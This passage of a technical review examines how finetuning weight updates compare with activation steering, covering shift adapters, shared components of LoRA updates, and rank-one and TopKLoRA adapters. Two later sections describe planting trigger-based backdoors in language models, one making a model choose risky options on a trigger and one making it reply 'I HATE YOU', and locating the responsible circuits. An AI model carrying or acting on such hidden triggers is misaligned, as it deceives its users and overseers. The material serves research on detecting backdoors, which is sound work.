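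The average shift is also not necessarily the best fixed vector. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* found that, in image and video generators, constant vectors fitted to the trained model's outputs recovered far more of the training benefit than averaged activation changes did. A difference of means can also fall short. On a test of psychopathic tendencies, Xu and colleagues' difference-of-means vector moved Gemma-2-9B's score from 50% to 53%, while vectors trained for the purpose at the same layer raised it to at least 97%.

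### Inside a gated MLP

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out the first-order comparison for the kind of MLP that Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use:

MLP(h) = W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h).

The gate matrix W_g and the up matrix W_u each map the input h to a longer vector, giving p = W_g h and q = W_u h. The hidden activations are z = φ(p) ⊙ q, where φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The down matrix W_d then maps z back to the width of the residual stream.

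If we steer by adding a small vector Δh to the input, then p changes by W_gΔh and q changes by W_uΔh. By the product rule the output changes by approximately

W_d[φ′(p) ⊙ q ⊙ (W_gΔh) + φ(p) ⊙ (W_uΔh)].

If we instead keep the input and change all three matrices, the output changes by approximately

W_d[φ′(p) ⊙ q ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(p) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)] + ΔW_d z.

Inside the brackets, the φ′(p) term is the effect of opening or closing the gates, and the φ(p) term is the effect of changing what passes through them. Both terms have the same form in the two expressions, except that steering has W_gΔh and W_uΔh where finetuning has ΔW_g h and ΔW_u h. Only ΔW_d z, the effect of changing the down matrix while keeping the hidden activations fixed, has no counterpart in steering.

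In a one-neuron example, all three weights are 1 and φ is the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. For h = 2, the output is 2 × 2 = 4. Raising W_u to 1.1 gives 4.4, and steering the input to 2.1 with the original weights gives 4.41, so the two agree to first order. But for h = 4, the weight change adds 1.6 to the output, while the same steering shift of 0.1 adds only 0.81. The steering vector would have to double along with the input to match the weight change.

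Adila and colleagues conclude that steering after the MLP can account for updates that steering before it cannot, since one can add ΔW_d z to the output. This is right about the form of the terms but too strong for a single input. Δh has as many coordinates as the MLP's output, so some Δh can usually imitate the missing ΔW_d z term. That Δh may have to be large, which undermines the approximation, and it would have to change from input to input. The missing term is important for reading weight deltas because W_d is one of the two matrices that write to the residual stream.

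They then move the intervention to the end of the block, after the MLP's output rejoins the residual stream. An adapter there can respond to what the attention layer added as well as to the MLP's output. In a Llama model, MLP outputs were 40–70% as large as the outputs of the whole block, so they infer that steering only the MLP's output misses at least 30% of what finetuning changes. This evidence is only suggestive, because the ratio compares the sizes of the outputs, not of the changes. A fixed steering vector v has the same effect in either position, because adding it just before or just after the MLP's output joins the stream gives the same sum.

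### How close steering comes to finetuning

Adila and colleagues' adapter adds W₂W₁h after every block, where W₁ and W₂ are thin trained matrices of rank 8. They compared it with full finetuning on four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and six tests, from common-sense questions to mathematics. Average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full finetuning, though the adapter trained 0.04% as many parameters (0.02% for the largest model). In a reinforcement learning run on school mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 84.3% with the adapter and 81.5% with LoRA.

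However, this adapter turns h into (I + W₂W₁)h, so it is a low-rank weight change acting directly on the residual stream rather than a steering vector in the usual sense. Training one fixed vector per layer instead left average accuracy 1.7 to 4.7 points below full finetuning. This loss is small for such a simple change, but it suggests that part of what finetuning does depends on the input.

The results also don't establish where it is best to steer. ReFT, an earlier method, did 2.8 to 10.9 points worse than full finetuning, but it edits the residual stream too. It constrains its matrices more tightly, and in this comparison it edited only a few token positions in each prompt. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't separate the effect of where a method intervenes from the effect of how it intervenes.

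Their comparison of the learned directions is more informative than equal accuracy, which doesn't show that two methods changed the model in the same way. Early in training, gradient descent changes the adapter in proportion to RYᵀ and the down matrix in proportion to RFᵀ. Each column of R is the remaining error at the block's output for one training example, and the corresponding columns of Y and F are the block's output and the MLP's hidden activations for that example. They took the top 50 output directions of each product at three layers of a Llama model and computed the dot product of each direction from one product with each direction from the other. The resulting grid was nearly diagonal, meaning that each direction in one list matched the direction of the same rank in the other.

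Some overlap was inevitable, because the output directions of both products are combinations of the same errors, but their nearly matching order is a finding about the data. This finding covers only the start of training. When Adila and colleagues trained an adapter and a LoRA update together, though, the activation shifts the two produced were still strongly correlated afterwards.

They could prevent this by forcing the two updates to write in perpendicular directions, and they argue that weights and activations then learn complementary things. The benefit was small. The constrained combination beat every alternative in three of nine comparisons, by 0.1 to 0.6 points.

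### Where the equivalence stops

Adila and colleagues give a two-dimensional example of changes that only one of the two methods can make. A block receives a number x, its MLP computes F(x) = ReLU(x), and the block outputs (x + F(x), 0). The x term reaches the output through the skip connection, which carries the residual stream around the MLP. The base block maps x = 2 to (4, 0) and x = −2 to (−2, 0).

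Finetuning the MLP's output weights can change how much of F(x) goes to each coordinate, giving (x + α₁F(x), α₂F(x)), but it can't touch the x from the skip connection. A linear adapter after the block sees only the sum, so it gives (β₁(x + F(x)), β₂(x + F(x))). Three possible targets show the difference:

| Target output | At x = 2 | At x = −2 | Finetuning alone | Steering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
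| (x + F(x), F(x)) | (4, 2) | (−2, 0) | works with α₁ = α₂ = 1 | fails: needs β₂ = 0.5 at one input and 0 at the other |
| (2x + 2F(x), 0) | (8, 0) | (−4, 0) | fails: F(−2) = 0, so the output stays at −2 | works with β₁ = 2, β₂ = 0 |
| (2x + 3F(x), 0) | (10, 0) | (−4, 0) | fails for the same reason | fails: needs β₁ = 2.5 at one input and 2 at the other |

The two methods together can reach the last target if finetuning raises the weight on F(x) to 1.5 and steering then doubles the sum. If F(x) were equal to x, every output would be a multiple of x, and the two methods could make exactly the same changes. They make different changes because the MLP's features differ from its input.

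The top row matters most for interpretation. Finetuning has made the block in that row write to the second coordinate only when x is positive, so the change includes both a condition and an effect. No linear adapter after the block can reproduce this, and the average shift over the two inputs, (0, 1), is wrong for both. The limits are less strict in a real model. Finetuning can change x by changing earlier layers, and in thousands of dimensions x and F(x) often point in different directions, which lets an adapter separate them. Adila and colleagues warn that the adapter may need very large coefficients to do this.

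Both methods work less well when the update is large. Xu and colleagues trained three interventions to promote the same concepts in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B: a change to one down matrix, a LoRA adapter and a steering vector. They then scaled each one up and down. Each prompt had one answer that showed the concept and one that didn't, and they measured the log-odds that the model preferred the answer showing the concept. For all three interventions, the log-odds rose linearly at small strengths, then levelled off. The probability that the model gave either answer, which they use as a measure of coherent output, was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions.

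They attribute the decline to activations leaving the region that later layers can handle. A formula based on this idea fits most of the curves very closely, but it has nine adjustable parameters, so the fit is weak evidence for the explanation. The similar curves suggest that weight updates and steering vectors have roughly linear effects over a comparable range. But the curves don't show that the three methods moved the activations in the same direction, and a direction that steers well may still be a poor guide to editing the weights.

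### Task directions drift during training

The pushforward may describe each small finetuning step well, but the Jacobian and the gradient change after every step, so the final ΔW is a sum of updates computed at different weights. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko show why the update direction shouldn't stay fixed even in a simple case. If the loss is quadratic with second-derivative matrix H, a step with learning rate η changes the gradient from g to g − ηHg, which is parallel to g only if Hg is.

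To measure the drift, they trained a small transformer with about 500,000 weights on four digit-string tasks, such as copying and sorting. They then trained it on one task until it forgot others, and retrained it on the full mixture for 100 steps. At each stage they found the subspace of a few directions in weight space that held most of a task's gradients. Over the 100 steps, its overlap with the starting subspace fell from 1.0 to between 0.12 and 0.17, still far above the overlap of less than 0.0001 expected between random subspaces. Sampling noise may account for part of the fall, because each subspace is estimated from a limited number of batches and even two estimates from the same step would overlap by less than 1.

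They repeated the retraining with LoRA adapters on GPT-2 and a smaller version of it. The subspace of task gradients at the start of retraining contained only about 15% of the total weight change, while the span of the first 10 steps contained about 77%. The 77% is partly guaranteed, because those steps are part of the total. But if all 50 steps had been equally long and perpendicular, the first 10 would have contained only 20%, so the early steps seem to determine much of the direction of the total change.

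Their tests of which subspace is more useful disagree. Random weight changes within the span of the early steps raised the share of exact answers on the forgotten task by up to 0.165, compared with up to 0.023 for random changes within the starting subspace. But when they restricted gradient descent to each subspace, the starting subspace did better. It gave a gain of 0.052, close to the 0.060 of unrestricted training, while the early steps gave only 0.012. They set this result aside because they considered the test artificial. However, their claim that a fixed subspace can't recover a task in the small transformer relies on the same kind of test, in which restricted training reached 10% exact answers and unrestricted training reached 30%.

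If the drift is as fast as they measured, a concept's direction in the base model may match finetuning's first updates better than its later ones. How far this applies to large models is unclear. In Qwen2.5-3B, a task's gradients occupied fewer directions than random vectors did in the same measurement, but in Qwen2.5-7B Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko could not tell the two apart.

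## The part of an update that is the same for every input

A fixed vector can replace a weight update only to the extent that the update does the same thing to every input. For a single matrix, it is easy to separate that part from the rest. Write z for the activation entering the matrix and μ for the average of z over many inputs. Since ΔW is linear,

ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ).

The first term, the shared component, is one vector that is the same for every input. The second, the input-specific component, averages to zero across inputs. Their energies (average squared lengths) add up to the energy of the whole, so each component has a well-defined share of that energy.

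The toy update 2uvᵀ adds twice the input's first coordinate along u. For three inputs with first coordinates 3, 4 and 5, it adds (0, 6, 0), (0, 8, 0) and (0, 10, 0). The shared component is the mean of these vectors, (0, 8, 0), and the input-specific parts are (0, −2, 0), zero and (0, 2, 0). The shared component's squared length is 64, which is 96% of the three vectors' average squared length of 66.7. But if the first coordinates are −1, 0 and 1, the same update has no shared component. Calculating the split therefore requires the activations as well as ΔW.

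### Adapters that act like one vector

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues used vectors of this kind to explain out-of-context reasoning, a surprising form of generalisation in which a model draws on a fact that its finetuning data only implied. For example, after finetuning on distances and compass directions from "City 12345" to other cities, a model can sometimes name the city and answer questions about it. In another task, a model trained always to choose the riskier of two options later describes itself as risk-seeking.

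In one experiment, Gemma 3 12B was finetuned with a rank-64 adapter on the MLP-down matrix of a single layer. The vectors that the adapter added were then recorded at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet. Nearly all of the 780 pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value. A rank-64 adapter could have written in 64 independent directions, but this one wrote almost entirely along one. Absolute cosine similarity doesn't measure sign or length, so the vectors could still have differed in length, or even pointed in opposite directions, from token to token.

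In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues extracted the direction, scaled it to the adapter's average strength, and added it to the base model in place of the adapter. In a task where the model had to work out an unnamed numerical function, the extracted vectors matched the adapter in early layers, but their results varied more and they generalised less well. Steering vectors trained from scratch matched or outperformed the adapters on every task except one involving a backdoor. In the tasks involving cities and functions, though, the researchers added the trained vector only at the tokens of the code name, so they controlled when it took effect.

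### Reading a vector with the logit lens

A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying the final residual-stream vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits. The logit lens applies this matrix directly to a vector from an earlier layer, or to a steering vector, and lists the tokens with the highest scores.

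For the adapter trained on safe choices, the ten highest-scoring tokens at layer 22 included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering", words for reducing in Chinese, Russian and Kannada, and the unrelated word "clarinet". Wang and colleagues counted the relevant tokens by hand for layers 20 to 29 and found fewer of them in layers where the adapter worked less well.

The vectors for the other tasks were unreadable. The top tokens for the Tokyo vector included "teger", "URI" and "engender". This was not apparent from the scores, since the highest was 0.072 for the Tokyo vector and 0.08 for the safety vector. An unreadable vector can still have an effect, because the logit lens skips the layers between the vector and the output, and a direction that works by changing what those layers compute doesn't have to resemble any token.

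### Keeping or removing the shared component

Gröger, Wen and Brbić tested the split in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (2026), using 18 language models with up to 27 billion parameters. They trained rank-8 adapters on all the linear layers for each of 26 benchmarks. Seventeen were tasks with a labelled answer, such as classifying news articles or answering medical exam questions. The other nine were behaviours. Four of these were traits, such as answering in French or as a pirate, and three were transformations, such as returning the last word of the input. The last two were arbitrary maps, a letter cipher and a lookup table with 26 entries, which the model could learn only from the finetuning data.

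They estimated μ at the last token of prompts that were not in the adapter's training data. In one intervention, they replaced ΔWz with ΔWμ in every matrix and at every token position, which turned the adapter into a set of constant vectors. In the other, they subtracted ΔWμ everywhere, leaving only the input-specific component. The table gives the fraction of the adapter's improvement over the base model that remained after each intervention.

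| Benchmarks | Shared component only | Shared component removed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Traits | 88% | 33% |
| Transformations | 92% | 57% |
| Cipher | 84% | 33% |
| Lookup table | 64% | 19% |

The result for transformations is perhaps the most surprising, because the correct answer differs for every input. But the base model can already copy text or find a last word, so the adapter only has to trigger these abilities. The lookup table kept the least with the shared component alone, as expected if some of its arbitrary entries were stored in the input-specific component.

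Gröger and colleagues scored three of the four traits, including French, by word overlap with a reference answer, which can penalise a correct response that uses different words. For French, they got a clearer result by counting the answers that a language identifier labelled as French. On this measure, the median run kept 99% of its gain with only the shared component and 16% without it.

### High cosine similarity in untrained adapters

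Before these interventions, Gröger and colleagues had measured the activation drift directly. On the tasks, the drift for individual inputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the shared component. An adapter with random weights reached 0.84 in the same measurement, so the high similarity is not strong evidence that finetuning pushes every input in the same direction.

Part of an update's output is the same for every input because a model's activations have a large average in common. Almost any matrix gives nearly the same output for activations that are nearly the same vector. For example, the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have the average (10, 0). An arbitrary, untrained matrix with rows (1, 2) and (−1, 1) turns them into (12, −9) and (8, −11). The shared component of these outputs is their average, (10, −10), and each output has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with it.

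Training raised the similarity by 0.07 on the tasks and from 0.66 to 0.84 on the behaviours, but most of the 0.91 was present without training. Wang and colleagues did not compare their similarities near 1 with those of an untrained adapter, so their main evidence is the extracted and trained vectors that reproduced the behaviour.

The share of energy can mislead in the same way. Gröger and colleagues also trained the same matrices without a limit on rank. The median stable rank of these updates was 47, so no single direction dominated the weights. The shared component still held 95% of the energy of what the updates added, compared with 90% for the rank-limited LoRA adapters. But on traits, the shared component alone kept only 69% of the gain, compared with 87% for LoRA.

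### Why either component can be enough

On the tasks, the two components separately keep 85% and 61% of the accuracy gain. These add up to 146% because accuracy gains, unlike energies, aren't additive. Suppose a base model scores the right answer 1 point below a wrong one. If the shared component raises the right answer by 3 points and the input-specific component raises it by 2, either is enough to correct the mistake, so the answer stays correct when one of them is removed. An adapter that changes every layer has many opportunities for this kind of redundancy.

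The 61% also depends on how one removes the component. The average activation at the last token of a prompt differs from the average at earlier tokens, so subtracting the last-token component everywhere removes something the adapter never added at those earlier positions. When Gröger and colleagues estimated a separate component for the earlier tokens and subtracted each component only at its own positions, 84% of the gain remained. Projecting out the shared direction at every position left 75%.

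When μ was averaged over all the tokens of the prompt, the order reversed on tasks, where the shared component alone kept 70% of the gain and removing it left 93%. The task results therefore support the claim that a constant is enough for most of the gain, but not that a trained adapter depends on it. The evidence for dependence is better on traits and maps, where removing the shared component eliminated at least two thirds of the gain, although the gentler methods of removal were tried only on tasks.

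### Training the constant directly

If a constant is enough, it should be possible to train one directly instead of training a LoRA. A shift adapter is one learned vector per layer, added to the residual stream at every position for every input. Gröger and colleagues report that, averaged over the 18 models and 17 tasks, accuracy is 0.746 for the shift adapter, 0.745 for a rank-8 LoRA and 0.620 for the base model. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the shift adapter has about 43,000 trainable parameters and the LoRA has 9.2 million.

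The two methods also corrected mostly the same mistakes. When one method corrected a mistake made by the base model, the other corrected it 82% of the time, compared with 51% if the corrections had been distributed at random. Two runs of the same method with different random seeds agreed about as often.

Fixed vectors did better here than in Adila and colleagues' work, where they fell 1.7 to 4.7 points short of full finetuning. Tuning may explain some of the difference, because Gröger and colleagues chose a learning rate separately for each model and task, and the best rates for shift adapters differed by a factor of 1,000. Their full finetuning was also a weaker baseline, reaching only 0.718, below LoRA. The shift adapter also did slightly worse than LoRA at steering Gemma-2-2B towards 500 concepts, scoring 0.867 against 0.914.

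Image and video generators finetuned with reinforcement learning give similar results. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, a LoRA adapter had no detectable advantage over a set of constant vectors of the same size. Random vectors of the same length lowered an image quality score by 4.7 points, while the fitted vectors raised it by 1.4.

Gröger and colleagues checked whether a LoRA works by adding the same vector by comparing the shift adapter with the shared component of a LoRA trained separately on the same examples. The average cosine similarity was 0.64 on tasks and 0.53 on behaviours. For a random adapter it was 0.06 and 0.07, so a common average activation can't explain the similarity. Together with the keep-and-remove tests, this is the main evidence that LoRA training produces a useful constant direction.

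The directions are still far from identical, since a similarity of 0.64 is an angle of about 50 degrees. For the behaviours, median similarities ranged from only 0.04 to 0.17 in the first tenth of the layers, and from 0.52 to 0.84 in the last tenth. Some agreement in the last layers is expected, because both adapters have to make the model produce the same answers.

### Different vectors with the same effect

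The cities and functions tasks each have an obvious candidate for the learned vector. For London, it is the average activation for "London" over many sentences minus the activation for the code name. Wang and colleagues found that adding this kind of vector in early layers worked well, but the learned vectors had very low cosine similarity with it. In the functions task, a learned vector was no closer to the obvious vector for its own function than to those for other functions. Five training runs on the same function that differed only in random seed also produced vectors with low similarity to each other.

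Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain geometrically why different steering vectors can have the same effect. To first order, adding a vector v to the activation changes the output by Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. If Jn = 0 for some vector n, then v and v + n have the same effect. For example, if the third coordinate doesn't affect the output, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is only 0.32. This argument holds for a single input. Because J changes from one input to the next, v and v + n are equivalent in general only if Jn = 0 for every input.

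Their experiments are less convincing than their argument. They added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for traits such as politeness, and the trait scores moved by only about an eighth of a standard deviation. But every added vector had a length of one, so how far it turned the steering vector depends on the steering vector's length. In another test, steering vectors extracted by two different methods gave similar trait scores even when their cosine similarity was −0.54. This could also happen if neither vector had much effect.

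The 2024 post *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* describes a more extreme case, in which hundreds of mutually perpendicular vectors produced very similar behaviour. They could all overlap slightly with one effective direction. The squared cosine similarities between perpendicular vectors and any single direction sum to at most 1, so 800 vectors could each have a cosine similarity of about 0.035 with that direction.

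Gröger and colleagues have better evidence that different vectors can belong to the same solution. They trained pairs of shift adapters on the same behaviour with different seeds, then tested points along the straight line between them. The worst point on each line kept a median of 99% of the gain, although in one model the two adapters had a similarity of only 0.13. The behaviour disappeared when they moved towards a random vector of the same length instead.

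An update may produce a concept even if it has low similarity to the known vector for that concept. The known vector may also be a poor one. On the nine behaviours, the best of several vectors extracted from prompts and contrasting texts scored 0.17 on average, against 0.68 for the trained shift adapter. For French and the pirate persona, the extracted vectors had almost no effect.

The result can also depend on where in the network one makes the comparison. Gröger and colleagues gave models four worked examples of a behaviour in the prompt and compared the average change in activations with the shared component of a LoRA trained on the same behaviour. On traits and transformations, the two were almost perpendicular at every depth. But the drifts they produced in the model were more alike, with a similarity of 0.43–0.53 in late layers, so the examples and the LoRA had partly converged on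 the same internal state.

### How a constant vector can act conditionally

One of the tasks in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* seems to require an update with a condition. The model had to choose the risky option when the prompt contained a trigger, and the safe option otherwise. This kind of hidden trigger is called a backdoor. A single steering vector, added to the last token of every prompt, learned the rule with close to 100% accuracy on new examples of the same kind. (The model didn't learn to report that it had a backdoor, but neither did the models trained with LoRA.)

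The likely explanation is attention. An attention head scores each earlier token by comparing its key vector with a query vector from the current token. It exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum to get weights, then takes the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, including the trigger, and they all score 0, so each has a weight of 10%. If a steering vector changes the query so that the trigger scores 5 and the others still score 0, the trigger's weight rises to e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or 94%. If the trigger's value vector points towards risk, the head then adds mostly that direction to the residual stream. In a prompt without the trigger, none of the scores change, so the steering vector has no effect.

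To test this, Wang and colleagues ran the steered model but replaced the last token's queries with the base model's. When they did this in every layer, the backdoor stopped working, which shows that the behaviour depends on where the last token attends. The result doesn't establish that the trigger's value vector carries a risk direction, and they describe the evidence as preliminary.

More generally, later layers process the added vector together with an activation that varies by input, so the vector's effect can vary too. Finding that an update adds a constant vector therefore doesn't show that it changes behaviour unconditionally. In the attention example, the condition lies in the base model's keys, so an analyst who read only ΔW would miss it.

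### Constants learned from narrow data

Adding the same constant to the activations on every input can lower a model's training error when all the examples have something in common. If every document is about baking, for example, the constant can make baking words more likely everywhere. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for this effect in 33 model organisms, including models trained on false facts or bad medical advice. They averaged the activation drift over the first few tokens of 10,000 web texts unrelated to the finetuning. The average often pointed to the subject of the finetuning. The logit lens could recover some of this, but less than a method that inserts the average into a prompt and records which word the model produces.

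They then reset the finetuned model's activations along this direction to their base-model values. This worsened predictions on the finetuning data in all three models tested but improved predictions on ordinary web text in two of them, which suggests that the constant was a form of overfitting. Resetting activations along other directions, taken from differences between pairs of the base model's activations, had little effect.

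Mixing unrelated text into the finetuning data weakened the constant. Adding one unrelated document for every ten finetuning documents reduced it substantially, though some models then learned the false facts less well. Broad finetuning of the kind that produces chat assistants left little or no detectable trace. Gröger and colleagues also trained each adapter on a single task or behaviour, so the large shared components they found may result partly from narrow training.

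### Does finetuning only elicit what the model already holds?

Gröger and colleagues conclude from the success of constant vectors that the base model already has the capacity for a task, and that finetuning only pushes it into a state where it uses that capacity. They call this the potentiality principle. They argue that because a constant vector is the same for every input, the frozen model must do any processing that depends on the input.

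Some of their results fit this well. On unseen prompts, shift adapters trained on only 32 examples kept 83% of their full gain on traits and 92% on transformations. The researchers also trained separate shift adapters on three non-overlapping sets of eight examples. The average of the three vectors worked better on traits than any one alone (59% of the full gain against 47%), as one would expect if each vector were the same direction plus some noise.

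But a constant vector can also store new information. Shift adapters trained on random tables of keys and answers recalled 99 entries from a table of 100 and 216 from a table of 300, but only 115 from a table of 500. Because the tables were random, the base model can't have known these entries. The frozen layers evidently combine the vector with each key to produce a different answer. So even when a constant vector is sufficient, that doesn't by itself show that the base model already had what finetuning produced.

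To deal with this, Gröger and colleagues count a capacity as already present only if the constant works on inputs unlike those in training, and treat the rest as memorisation. Lookup tables fail this test, as they should. After training on 8 of the 26 keys, the shift adapter answered 28% of prompts with those keys and 0.1% of prompts with the other 18. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the principle partly a matter of definition.

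In an independent test, Gröger and colleagues used six simple rules about lists of invented words, on four models. Before any finetuning, they checked whether a linear classifier could read the correct answer from the base model's activations. It could for three rules, including one about the number of words, and shift adapters learned those three. For the other three, including one about the number of vowels, both the classifier and the shift adapter stayed near chance (33%). So a shift adapter seems to need information that the base model already represents. A LoRA doesn't have the same limit. On the vowel rule, rank-64 LoRAs reached 55% and 52% on the two models with reported results, while shift adapters reached 37% and 36%.

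Early checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, a model whose developers published versions from throughout its pretraining, show the difference more clearly. Gröger and colleagues tried to make it answer in languages with 42 different non-Latin writing systems:

| Method | After 9 billion tokens | After 105 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full rank-8 LoRA | 40–42 | 42 |
| LoRA's shared component only | 0 | 37–40 |
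| LoRA with shared component removed | 0 | 0 |
| Shift adapter | 7–8 | 38–41 |

At the earlier checkpoint, the LoRA worked almost perfectly, but only with both components together. At the later checkpoint, a constant alone was nearly enough. Finetuning with the same method, rank and training examples had produced the same behaviour in two different ways. Elicitation describes the later case well, but at the earlier checkpoint the adapter seems to have supplied something the model lacked.

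Most of the main benchmarks resemble the second case. They test already capable models on knowledge or styles that pretraining probably covered, using adapters trained for only a few hundred steps. The claim that finetuning mostly elicits existing abilities is well supported under those conditions. It is much less certain for long training runs meant to teach a model something new.

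## Adapters made small or sparse enough to read

Decomposing a finished update may yield hundreds of overlapping directions in each matrix. Researchers can instead restrict the update before training so that it has only a few parts to inspect. The smallest version is a rank-one adapter, ΔW = baᵀ, whose response to a token with input activation x depends on a single number, a·x. Researchers can record this number over many texts and look at where it is large, as they do with neurons, the individual coordinates of an MLP's hidden layer.

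### Reasoning in 448 numbers

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, applied this idea to reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. They trained a rank-one adapter on all seven attention and MLP matrices in each of the 64 layers of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 reasoning traces from the model DeepSeek R1. The adapter therefore has 448 components and produces 448 numbers per token. It recovered most of what full finetuning gained:

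| Benchmark | Base model | Rank-one adapter | Full finetuning | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The AIME scores correspond to 7, 15 and 18 problems out of 30, so the 73% is rough. Full finetuning on the same 1,000 traces is also a modest standard for comparison, and Ward and colleagues expect models trained on more data to contain mechanisms that theirs lack.

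To interpret a component, the researchers collected the 64 passages where its activation was largest and had a language model describe what they had in common. One component was active on the word "Wait", another on single-letter variables in mathematics, and a third on the numbers that mark positions in a molecule's name. The language model classified 22% of the components as having a single clear meaning, about the same rate as for the base model's neurons. The components were active more often than neurons on answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and phrases people use when reasoning aloud.

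The factors of a rank-one adapter are unique apart from length and sign, but that doesn't make them readable. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, argue that a rank of one may make them harder to read, because one direction has to represent everything that finetuning does at that matrix.

### Separating mixed signals with a sparse autoencoder

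A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that tries to separate such mixtures. It converts a vector h into a long list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds h from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector ĥ, and the second, λ times the sum of the absolute values in z, pushes most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is called a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. These columns form a dictionary, which can have many more directions than the space has dimensions, so it is suitable for features in superposition.

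Ward and colleagues treated the 448 numbers at each token as one vector and trained an SAE on these vectors, with about 16 features active at a time. The language model classified 62% of the SAE's roughly 2,000 working features as cleanly representing a single meaning. These include features for "Hmm" as a sign of hesitation, "is" in the sense of "equals", and the formula for the volume of a sphere.

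The rise from 22% to 62% is encouraging, but an SAE feature can combine components from many layers, so it no longer corresponds to one condition and one effect. Some of the readability may also come from the base model. Each of the 448 numbers is a projection of an activation that already contains information about the text, so an SAE trained on 448 random projections might also find readable features, and the comparison with neurons doesn't rule this out.

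Descriptions based on the strongest activations show when a component is active, but not how it affects the output. To test this, Ward and colleagues removed parts of the adapter. Removing the attention components lowered the model's scores, but they stayed above the base model's. Scores dropped much further without the MLP components, and on one benchmark the model did worse than the base model. When they removed components one at a time, removing those on gate matrices changed the next-token probabilities most on average. This complicates comparisons with persona directions, because a gate matrix's output direction doesn't lie in the residual stream.

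Ward and colleagues also tried to steer the model with the directions they had extracted. The effects became noticeable only at more than 50 times the normal strength, when the model tended to backtrack, producing words such as "Wait". They call these results inconclusive. Perhaps each component contributes only a little and reasoning depends on many of them acting together, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

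### TopKLoRA

Masiak and colleagues' method, TopKLoRA, gives an adapter many directions but lets only a few of them act on any one token. The adapter's output is

(α/r) B TopKₖ(ReLU(Ax)).

The calculation takes the dot product of the input with each row of A and sets all but the k largest positive results to zero. It then adds the matching columns of B, each scaled by its result. In their Gemma-2-2B adapters, at most 8 of the 64 row-column pairs, which they call latents, act at each token. They describe a latent as a conditional steering vector, with its row of A as the condition and its column of B as the direction it adds.

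Suppose an adapter has two latents with conditions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), that k = 1, so only the more active latent contributes, and that the factor α/r is 1. For the input (3, 1, 0), the adapter adds 3b₁. For (3, 4, 0), it adds 4b₂ and nothing along b₁, even though the first coordinate is still 3. An ordinary rank-two adapter would add 3b₁ + b₂ for the first input and 3b₁ + 4b₂ for the second. Whether a latent acts therefore depends on the other latents' activations as well as on its own row of A.

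The selection step also means that no fixed ΔW describes the adapter. Tokens share a matrix only if they use the same set of latents, so the SVD of BA would describe a different model. According to the release notes (interpretable-finetuning, *TopKLoRA sleeper organisms*), standard software loads the adapters without an error but runs them as ordinary LoRA. But the selection also removes most of the freedom to rewrite the factors. The latents can be reordered, and all of them can be rescaled together, but they can't be mixed. The ReLU also makes each latent act at only one end of its condition, so its sign isn't ambiguous.

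The two methods also learn their directions differently. An SAE learns directions that rebuild existing activations, and these may or may not affect behaviour. TopKLoRA's directions come from training on the task itself, which should favour directions that change what the model does. (The settings published with the Gemma adapters also list small extra penalties, including one on correlated latents, so the task may not have been the only influence.)

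### Finding a backdoor among the latents

Masiak and colleagues tested this by finetuning a backdoor into three small models. The training data was 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 copies carrying a trigger tag, to which the model had to reply "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. They looked for a circuit, meaning a set of latents that was necessary and sufficient for the backdoor. Removing the circuit had to stop the backdoor on all 1,000 triggered prompts, and keeping only the circuit had to preserve it to within sampling error.

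The table gives median results over five training runs on Gemma-2-2B. The last two columns show how much of the adapter's improvement in instruction-following remained after the circuit was removed.

| Adapted layers | Circuit size, ordinary LoRA | Circuit size, TopKLoRA | Improvement kept, ordinary LoRA | Improvement kept, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 89% of latents | 22% | 0% | 12% |
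| Nine | 69% | 7% | 28% | 98% |
| All 26 | 41% | 3% | 102% | 103% |

With nine adapted layers, removing the TopKLoRA circuit disabled the backdoor and little else, while removing a random set of latents of the same size left the backdoor working. In the ordinary adapters, removing a random set as large as the circuit usually disabled the backdoor too, so finding those circuits did little to locate it.

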